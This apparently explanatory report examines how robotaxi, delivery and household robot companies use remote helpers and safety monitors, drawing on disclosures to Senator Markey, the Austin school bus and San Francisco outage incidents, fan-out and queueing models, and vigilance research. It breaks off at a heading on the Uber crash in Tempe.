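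Software then assigns the request. Waymo matches each request with an available helper from a common pool who has passed a test for that type of task. An easy task might be to check whether the cabin is clean, and a harder one might be to suggest a path around an obstacle. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. Tesla's helpers watch a queue and can connect only to the car the software assigns them. When Zoox's helpers are too busy, the company can call in more of them, move sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

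Zoox's helpers see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and also see the car's planned next move. The plan can matter as much as the video. A car waiting behind a row of parked vehicles looks normal until the helper sees that its software has classified them as a traffic queue.

The helper may answer a factual question, approve the car's plan or suggest another one. Motional gives the example of a plan with two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's helpers respond to requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car keeps driving itself while it waits. It resolves the vast majority of its questions before a helper answers.

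If advice arrives, the car compares it with what its sensors now detect. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the helper proposed that it merge again, and it did. If a Motional helper cannot solve the problem remotely, the car stays stopped and the company may send someone to it.

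Every company keeps some record of these sessions. Aurora starts recording when a helper opens the assistance software and links the session to the helper's user identity. May Mobility adds each helper's proposals to the vehicle's log and records the helpers' screens throughout their shifts. Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. A Waymo helper who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain before taking live requests again. Motional can also use helper-reviewed paths as training data so that its cars need less help later.

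### Where advice ends and remote driving begins

In remote driving, any delay in the connection also delays steering and braking. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph covers about 4 metres in that time, not counting the remote driver's reaction time. At 10 mph, it covers about 1.3 metres.

Tesla is the only one of the seven whose helpers drive cars on public roads. In a letter to Markey, Tesla said they do so as a last resort, to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. A helper can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at no more than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says direct control starts only from a standstill, which is a stricter condition. The software also checks the connection and the car's condition before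 it accepts a command.

Remote drivers have crashed within those limits. In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor inside asked for support. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) counted a third crash, in Houston. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* places it on a dead-end residential road. By November, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted five interventions by remote drivers in the latest federal crash reports.

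A low speed limit makes such crashes less severe, but a car that mounts a kerb at 8 mph can still badly injure anyone standing there. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate because Tesla does not publish how often its helpers drive. Tesla's stated reason for remote driving, that it avoids waiting for someone to reach the car, also fits the first two crashes poorly, since a safety monitor was already behind the wheel both times, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

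Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained helper in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. It falls between the two categories because a person starts the movement but cannot freely adjust how the car carries it out.

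Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration. Interiano also presents this as a security measure, since an intruder who broke into the system could not drive the truck. However, a stranded truck may have to wait for someone to arrive.

Helpers can affect safety a great deal without driving. May Mobility told Markey that its helpers have no access to the controls, but may suggest or approve choices that take the vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane and the preset rules forbid crossing a solid line. If the helper approves crossing it, the software still does all the steering, but the vehicle enters the oncoming lane because a person removed a limit. Whether a helper advises or drives therefore determines who controls the vehicle from moment to moment, but not how much depends on the helper's judgement.

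### What the seven companies disclosed

The table combines the companies' letters with later answers to Markey's staff. Delays are one-way and in milliseconds.

| Company | The most a helper can do | Delay | Where helpers work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | US |
| May Mobility | Approve actions outside preset behavior | 100 to 140; worst case 500 | Michigan | US |
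| Motional | Approve or suggest a path, or direct the car to move or stop | 300 to the helper, 80 back | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 | United States | US |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years |
| Waymo | Suggest a path; prompt a 2 mph movement (unused outside training) | Median 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine |
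| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Worst case 333 | United States | US |

Six of the letters say plainly that the vehicle can reject a helper's advice. Tesla's letter describes limits on the commands the car accepts, and Markey's office counts Tesla among the companies that promise their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

Markey asked companies how long it takes from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it, and from the person's action until the vehicle responds. The figures they gave mostly cover only the time a signal spends travelling. A vehicle may wait much longer for a free helper, who then needs time to understand the scene. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is the only published answer that covers the whole exchange, but it is an average, so it does not show how long the longest waits are.

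Markey's office points out that Waymo's overseas connection is two-thirds slower than its domestic one, and argues that the distance adds risk. If a whole exchange takes five seconds, however, using a helper in the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds, or 4 percent. Someone walking at a normal pace covers 28 centimetres in 0.2 seconds and 7 metres in five seconds. Advice from either country can be out of date when it arrives, so the vehicle has to check it against current sensor data. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous.

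The office's concern about local knowledge is harder to dismiss. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, so they have not had to pass an American driving test. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules, tests their English and keeps the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. The office also warns that the overseas centres may be governed by foreign laws rather than American cybersecurity and data-protection requirements. Waymo replies that helpers work on monitored company devices and that it encrypts all communication with its cars.

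Training and working hours also vary. Motional trains its helpers for about 60 days. May Mobility's helpers start in simulation, then assist real vehicles on private roads, and finally on public roads. Waymo retrains all its helpers every six months. A shift at May Mobility lasts 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes, while Aurora's helpers work 12-hour day or night shifts. None of the companies published error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the longer shifts or the shorter training lead to more mistakes.

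### The Austin school bus

The best-documented mistake by a remote helper happened on 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes each way, with no barrier between the two directions, and Texas law required drivers on both sides to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

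An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo on its right and passed the bus. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

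As a safety engineer would want, the software stopped the car, flagged its uncertainty and sent a remote helper the right question. It then accepted a wrong answer, although Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe suggestions. The NTSB has not explained why the car accepted the answer, but a design that relies on the robot to reject bad advice has two likely weaknesses.

One is that the robot asks about the very thing it is unsure of, so it has little basis for contradicting the reply. Let *p* be the probability that the signals are active, as the software estimates it before asking, and *e* the share of such questions that helpers get wrong. After the answer "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

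*p* × *e* / [*p* × *e* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)]

Suppose that a car's software starts with a 70 percent probability that going is unsafe, and that remote helpers are wrong 1 percent of the time. If the helper answers "No" when asked whether there is a danger, the probability falls to about 2 percent, and a car that acts on this figure may well go. If the software starts at 99 percent, the same answer lowers the probability only to 50 percent, and the car should stay where it is. The robot can therefore correct its helper when it is already nearly certain, but it also has the least reason to ask for help then.

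The other weakness is that a collision check can miss a danger the robot's sensors can't yet detect. A car can refuse a path because its sensors detect a cyclist in it. But drivers have to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out even when the road looks empty, because a child may run out from behind the bus. A collision check would find nothing wrong with passing the bus until the child appeared. In Sinha and colleagues' terms, the check covers physical safety, while the helper's answer was about what a stop arm means.

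Developers could make the car treat the two answers differently. A wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting behind a line it could have crossed, usually for less than a minute, whereas a child may die after a wrong "No". The car could therefore stay put after a "No" until its own sensors also indicate that the lights are off and the arms have folded in, or until a second helper agrees. However, a bad camera angle could mislead both helpers.

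Markey's office asks whether the helper held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The helper was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this error. An outdated picture is also unlikely unless the connection was far slower than usual. The median delay from Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the arms were still out when the car passed. One error in Michigan does not prove that helpers in the Philippines are equally reliable. Comparing them would require Waymo to publish each centre's error rate on the same type of question.

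Helpers in Novi also respond after collisions. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a helper in Novi called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. No helper could have prevented the collision, because Waymo's helpers do not watch cars continuously and their answers take seconds to arrive.

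### The recall and the incidents after it

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses a month before the Austin case, for a different fault. The company explained that fault to the federal regulator of vehicle safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its signals were still active.

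Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. According to Topka of NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), the Austin school district counted 19 illegal school bus passes and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were being picked up and dropped off. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Waymo announced the recall in December but declined to suspend its service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, as reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

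The recall concerned a decision the software made by itself. In the January case, the software stopped correctly, but a person gave it permission to go. Fixing the first fault would not prevent the second, and a regulator who counted only illegal passes could not tell them apart.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency had found that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has published how many of the later incidents involved a remote helper. The NTSB's only account of the January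 case so far is its preliminary one from March 2026, which gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Koopman argues that while Waymo worked on the fault, it could have put safety drivers in its cars during school hours or used bus-tracking software to keep the cars away from buses. He attributes the large number of reports from Austin to the cameras on school buses there, which record vehicles passing illegally. In Atlanta, the reports depend on somebody happening to see a violation. Without the bus cameras, Waymo might have been the only one to know when a remote helper gave a wrong answer that caused no crash.

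### Whether to publish how often helpers intervene

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles call for help and what proportion of those help sessions change the vehicle's driving plan. All seven withheld the figures. Markey's office argues that companies which advertise the safety of driverless vehicles should tell the public how much human guidance they use, and that regulators cannot judge the risks without this information. It considers Tesla's silence the most worrying because Tesla's helpers can also drive the vehicles.

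Waymo says the raw number of requests for remote help is "not material" to how well its software performs, since its cars send many requests that they then resolve alone. May Mobility argues that companies do not measure sessions in a standard way, so their numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. Several companies describe the figures as trade secrets, and Nuro adds that disclosing details of its operations could create security vulnerabilities.

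The companies are right that a count of requests can mislead. Consider two invented fleets, each driving 100,000 miles, whose helpers are wrong 1 percent of the time:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 1,000 | 200 |
| Requests that the vehicle resolves first | 900 | 50 |
| Answers that the vehicle uses | 100 | 150 |
| Wrong answers that it uses | 1 | 1.5 |

Fleet A requests help five times as often but depends less on its helpers. If companies had to publish only the first row, they would also have a reason to make their vehicles request help less often, which could be dangerous.

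This is a good argument for publishing the other rows as well. Markey had already asked for something close to the third row, the proportion of sessions in which a person changes the driving plan, and the objection to raw counts does not apply to it. Publishing how many of the helpers' wrong answers the vehicles rejected would directly test the companies' central safety claim. Waymo already reviews samples of its helpers' answers for correctness, so it probably has much of the data needed.

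Motional reported that about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6 percent by March 2026. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around such obstacles. The percentages don't show whether the cars use less remote help overall, because the total number of sessions could have risen. Motional also reported that no remote helper had contributed to a crash or near miss.

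Commercial secrecy is a better reason for keeping the figures out of a public letter than for keeping them from a regulator. Aurora and Waymo offered Markey's office further private discussions, and Tesla was willing to look for another way to address the questions. Public crash reports cannot replace the missing figures, even though Waymo and Zoox leave their crash descriptions unredacted, because cases like the one in Austin involve no crash.

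Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

### Delivery robots and household robots

Remote driving is easier to justify on a sidewalk than on a road because delivery robots are slower and much lighter than cars. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, about a ninth of what a car covers at 30 mph. Serve's robots brake if a supervisor's command risks a collision, which is the same kind of veto that robotaxi companies describe. The veto also has the same limit, since a robot can detect a wall in its path more easily than it can tell that a supervisor has misread a crossing signal.

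In homes, a remote helper often has to move the robot's arms, because telling a robot to fold a shirt is of little use if it does not know how. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO household humanoid in October 2025, it offered remote sessions in which its staff would guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Owners would choose when a session took place, and could declare rooms off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view.

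Remote help intrudes on privacy much more in a home than in a robotaxi. Motional gives its helpers only the outside cameras, with no view or sound from the cabin. A household robot's helpers can't be limited in this way, because everything the robot needs to see is indoors, including medicines, letters, children and guests who never agreed to be filmed. People on a sidewalk haven't agreed to it either, but they are in public.

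Deleting the video after each session protects privacy only if no other copy exists. May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streams to helpers, but it records their screens, and those recordings presumably show much of what the helpers saw. A company that trains its robots on remote sessions has a stronger reason to keep the recordings, since the training may reduce how often a stranger has to look into a customer's home later.

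Some privacy measures make it harder for the helper to prevent harm. Blurring the video may hide a child reaching for a hot pan, and the robot may knock something over in a room the helper isn't allowed to see. Few households would accept someone watching the robot all the time. Help on request exposes much less of the home, but it leaves the family to notice any danger the robot misses.

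## How many robots one person can support

Remote help saves labour only if one helper can support many robots. Roboticists call the number of robots one person can handle *fan-out*. Fan-out depends on how long a robot can work alone and how much of a person's time it needs afterwards.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from *neglect tolerance*, the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction effort* is the work of dealing with the robot, which they say is usually proportional to time. Writing *NT* for the first and *IE* for the second:

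fan-out = (*NT* + *IE*) / *IE*

If a robot works alone for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can handle 60 such robots, a fan-out of 60. Either doubling the 59 minutes or halving the one minute raises the fan-out to 119. An ordinary car can be left alone for almost no time, so its fan-out is close to 1.

The two quantities are not independent. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the robot needed more of a person's attention overall. A company can also raise neglect tolerance by slowing its robots down, but this gets no more work done.

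Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to deal with next, understanding its situation, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots in more varied situations. If this adds 30 seconds to the one-minute interaction in the example, fan-out falls from 60 to about 40. Robotaxi companies avoid some of this extra time by having software assign each request, but the helper still has to make sense of an unfamiliar street.

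At first, Olsen and Wood measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress. This overestimated neglect time, because people using the robots stepped in earlier. They could see a robot heading for a dead end, or they did not trust it and gave it shorter tasks. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person thinks it can. In its study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the error grew as people's estimates moved further from the robots' real ability.

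The formula measures productivity and leaves out danger. A robot that works well for 59 minutes on average may still do something harmful in its second minute, and one serious accident in a million hours would hardly change its fan-out.

### A help centre as a queue

Fan-out is an average, so it doesn't show how long a robot waits when several need help at once. Suppose 3,000 robots each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute. Fifty requests arrive in an average minute, enough to keep 50 helpers busy on average. A centre with exactly 50 helpers would still fall behind, because helpers cannot use a quiet minute to answer requests that have not come yet. The waits below come from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another.

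| Helpers on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 84% | 60 seconds |
| 55 | 38% | 12 seconds |
| 60 | 12% | 6 seconds |
| 70 | 0.5% | 3 seconds |

Seventy helpers can cope easily, although about 20 of them are idle at any moment.

If something then makes every robot ask three times an hour, 150 requests arrive each minute. The helpers answer 70 of them, so the backlog at first grows by 80 a minute. Its growth slows because a robot that is waiting for an answer makes no new requests. The backlog stops growing when about 1,530 robots, just over half the fleet, are waiting, and each waits about 22 minutes for a one-minute answer. Even if the robots then went back to asking once an hour, the helpers would need about another 47 minutes to clear the queue.

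A surge in requests also changes when a robot should ask for help. A question worth asking when the answer takes a minute may not be worth asking if the robot has to wait 22 minutes in a traffic lane. A robot that doesn't account for the length of the queue will keep adding requests to it during a surge.

### Ratios in working fleets

Waymo's figures from February 2026 put about 70 helpers on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per helper. This ratio does not show how close the service is to its limit, because Waymo does not disclose how often its cars request help. The 70 also include the specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency responders, so fewer than 70 are available for routine questions.

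However, not all 3,000 vehicles drive at once. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week. If we assume they average 15 mph while driving, about 1,600 are driving at any moment, or 23 per helper. We can also calculate helper time per ride, which doesn't require assuming a speed. With 70 helpers on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 hours of helper time a week for more than 400,000 rides. That is an average of at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

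Other companies publish less. When Senator Markey asked for ratios of helpers to vehicles, Interiano's answer for Aurora listed the subjects the company's policies cover but gave no ratio. At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to state the company's ratio, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had published the two numbers needed to calculate a worldwide ratio.

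For delivery robots, the clearest figure comes from Seoul, where one operator supervises more than 20 Baemin robots. Those robots need a person for 0.8 percent of their distance. If they also needed one for 0.8 percent of their time, the fan-out formula would allow 125 robots per operator. The lower actual number may mean that interventions are slow or that the company keeps people in reserve. It may also mean little, since the whole Gangnam fleet has only a few more than 20 robots.

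A higher ratio does not always mean better robots, because a company can also raise it by letting them wait longer for an answer.

### When one event affects every robot

The 70 helpers in the example could cope because the robots' problems were unrelated. Only some robots met roadworks at any one time, so the number needing help stayed near 50. A power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update gives many robots the same problem at the same time, so average request rates from ordinary days are a poor guide to staffing for such events.

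A larger fleet needs fewer helpers per robot on ordinary days, but staffing it that way leaves it more exposed to a shared event. With ten times as many robots, ordinary requests would keep 500 helpers busy on average, and random variation would be proportionally smaller. About 560 helpers would keep waits as rare as 70 did for the smaller fleet, so the ratio could rise from 43 robots per helper to 54. But if every robot tripled its requests, 1,500 would arrive each minute, and the larger centre could answer only 37 percent of them as they came in, compared with 47 percent at the smaller one.

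Robots can also delay one another. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) that Waymo's cars sometimes travel in a long line. He said that if the first car can't determine how to proceed, the cars behind it stop too. One unanswered request for help can then hold up many vehicles, including some that didn't need it.

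### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Most of the timeline below comes from Waymo's filing to California's transport regulator (2026). The row for 6 to 8 p.m. comes from the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
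| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning some cars to their depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for help rise well above their usual level, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the return of its cars |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about autonomous vehicles |

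Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that they may go, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and that the delayed answers added to congestion.

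The spike in requests must have been sharp. Even if all 7,000 crossings had produced a one-minute request, they would have kept only about 20 helpers busy if spread evenly from noon to 5:55 p.m. If half had come in the last 55 minutes, they would have occupied about 64 helpers, on top of ordinary requests from other cities. Waymo has not explained why the surge began five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set just before 5 p.m., so darkness may have made unlit signals harder to recognise, and evening traffic may have made the intersections harder to cross.

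Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The 829 Waymo vehicles that drove in the area averaged almost two long stops each, so some accounts, including SFCTA's, are wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve a vehicle in at least 63 cases.

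These figures can't show how many stops the backlog caused because, as Waymo points out, they include cars held up by congestion or by other drivers. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which represents competitors of the robotaxis, says the number of requests, the response times and the number of cars that stalled while waiting are missing. It adds that stops shorter than two minutes can also cause long jams. Waymo's own account establishes that slow answers made the traffic worse, but not what share of the stops they caused.

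Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Evidence from Waymo's telephone line for emergency services supports this. San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., partly because stopped cars were blocking emergency vehicles. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo later said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on this line.

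The 31 calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, including time on hold. Over five hours, that would have occupied about half of one person's time. Moving the cars would have taken more work, but one or two people who did nothing else could probably have answered most calls promptly. The line had also worked badly before the outage. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, according to SFMTA, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

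### What Waymo changed after the outage

Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for help. At the March hearing, product director Chinmay Jain said that cars facing dark signals in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first and gave its hotline staff more training. It would not tell the city's supervisors when it would increase its capacity to respond.

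Reducing requests is a sensible way to handle a surge. In the invented example, the centre would need 80 more helpers within minutes, and no company can find that many trained people so quickly. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and helpers lose the chance to correct a car that no longer requests one. The effect on safety depends on how often helpers used to tell a car at a dark signal to stay put, which Waymo has not published.

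SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. It also wants companies to test the plans in joint exercises with the city. An exercise could reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in normal operation, such as an emergency line that depends on the same overloaded staff as the cars.

### The traffic jams of 4 July 2026

Waymo had more warning before the Fourth of July fireworks, which drew more than 100,000 people to San Francisco's waterfront. It sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and agreed to restrict where passengers could hail its cars. Fire chief Dean Crispen told the New York Times that Waymo also had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles (republished in The Star as *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026).

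Even so, Waymos began stalling in the growing traffic more than two hours before the fireworks show, and several ran out of battery power. Tow trucks could not reach them, and the cars stayed there for two hours, according to a letter from the city's emergency management department. KQED reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the event. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of stranded cars in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. After the show, some drivers spent more than three hours behind the robotaxis.

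None of these accounts mentions a backlog of requests for help. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures contributed to the congestion and that its roadside team worked with the authorities to clear the cars. Slow answers may have played a part, but faster ones could not have moved a car that had a dead battery or was blocked by traffic.

That night, there were too few people and trucks at the scene, where one person's fan-out is much lower. Seventy remote helpers could answer 30 one-minute questions in a minute, but if a roadside crew needed an hour to reach and remove each car, ten crews would need three hours to clear 30 cars. The jam that trapped the cars also kept the tow trucks away, so the robots and the trucks shared a common cause of failure. More remote helpers would not have solved this, but it might have helped to keep cars out of the area or send them away with enough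 charge before the crowd arrived.

Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it is "always evaluating ways" to cope better with major disruptions, but it named no specific change. According to EVwire, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make operators prove through tests and exercises that they are ready for major events before they deploy their vehicles. Such tests would have to include the roadside crews as well as the remote helpers.

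## How well people watch a robot that rarely fails

A robot that makes an error with high confidence does not request help, so a person has to notice the error. Companies therefore often put a person called a *safety monitor* in or near a robot they are still testing, to watch it continuously and stop it or take over when necessary. The best-studied monitors sit in automated cars. Their job is hard to do well, and it gets harder as the car improves.

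### Why better robots get less attention

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem and draws on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, which often means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Manual skills also fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner.

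Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks the up-to-date understanding of events that comes from being in control. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build up that understanding. Yet a sudden takeover demands more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong.

Bainbridge added that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. She wrote, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." This is less of a problem for a robot car than for a chemical plant, because a monitor doesn't need to follow the car's calculations to see that it is about to hit someone.

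The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that vigilance declines largely because experimenters impose artificial monitoring tasks on people in the laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, treats the criticism as serious but cites similar declines in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring.

The effect can cancel out much of the benefit of better software. In an invented example, a car makes a dangerous error once every 10 hours and its monitor catches 99 percent of them, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes such an error once every 1,000 hours, or about twice in a monitor's working year. If the monitor now catches only half of them, one gets through every 2,000 hours. The software is a hundred times better, but the supervised car is only twice as safe. If the monitor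 stopped paying attention and caught none, one would get through every 1,000 hours, the same rate as before the improvement.

### How trust grows over a few drives

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports two simulator studies in which 45 people each made five 25-minute city drives, a day or two apart. The car steered, braked and obeyed traffic lights by itself, but participants were responsible for watching it. They had a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach. An eye-tracking camera set off a warning if they looked away from the road for more than 5 seconds at a stretch, or for 10 seconds in any 30.

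The researchers also staged a failure in which the car did not respond properly to traffic while its display still showed the system as active. The camera was there to keep people attentive, but Nkusi and colleagues still describe their behavior as alarming because of the number of safety-critical responses to these failures. Each participant drove with the system for only about two hours in all.

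In the second study, the car sometimes alerted drivers that it had reached a limit and gave them 4 seconds' notice to take over. These alerts kept people's trust closer to the car's real ability, helped them keep monitoring and improved their interventions. People may therefore watch a robot more attentively if it occasionally shows its limits than if it seems perfect.

Such experiments may still overestimate how well people monitor robots. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a 2026 study, notes that its participants faced far more hazards than drivers meet on real roads, so they expected to have to react. Someone who has watched a robot for weeks without seeing a failure would probably react more slowly.

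### The seconds an intervention takes

To prevent a collision, a human monitor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. The times below are illustrative, for a car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph).

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the car is not slowing down | 1.0 s | 15 m |
| Understanding that it is heading for a pedestrian | 0.8 s | 12 m |
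| Deciding to brake instead of steering | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |
| Moving a foot to the brake and pressing it | 0.7 s | 10.5 m |
| Total | 3.0 s | 45 m |

If a monitor takes three seconds to respond, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres before it starts to brake. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 16 metres, so the car needs 61 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 50 metres away, the car hits them at about 12 metres per second. A monitor who responded in two seconds would stop the car with 4 metres to spare. A sidewalk robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers only 4.5 metres in three seconds, so a monitor walking beside it has a much easier task.

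The monitor also starts braking later than a driver would. A driver can brake on seeing the pedestrian, but a monitor first has to see whether the car will brake by itself. If the car normally starts braking 40 metres before a crossing, the monitor can't tell that it has failed until 40 metres remain. If the monitor then takes three seconds to respond, the car reaches the crossing before they touch the brake.

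Most takeover studies avoid this complication by having the car sound an alert. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and defined takeover time as the interval between the alert and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another found an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably more alert than volunteers in a simulator.

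Average response times don't show the slow responses that cause crashes. In one group that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A driver one standard deviation slower than average would take 5.4 seconds, and in that time a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 81 metres. People also respond more slowly in heavy traffic; in another experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic.

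A quick response isn't always a good one. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that faster takeovers can involve abrupt braking, smaller safety margins and swerving. These studies also measure takeover time only up to the first deliberate movement, before the driver has stabilised the car.

When the car gives no alert, drivers have to notice a failure before they can respond to it. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises experiments on such "silent failures". In one, drivers who were doing something else responded more slowly when lane-keeping failed and strayed from their lane more often. In another, drivers braked later than they did when driving manually.

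### The Uber crash in Tempe

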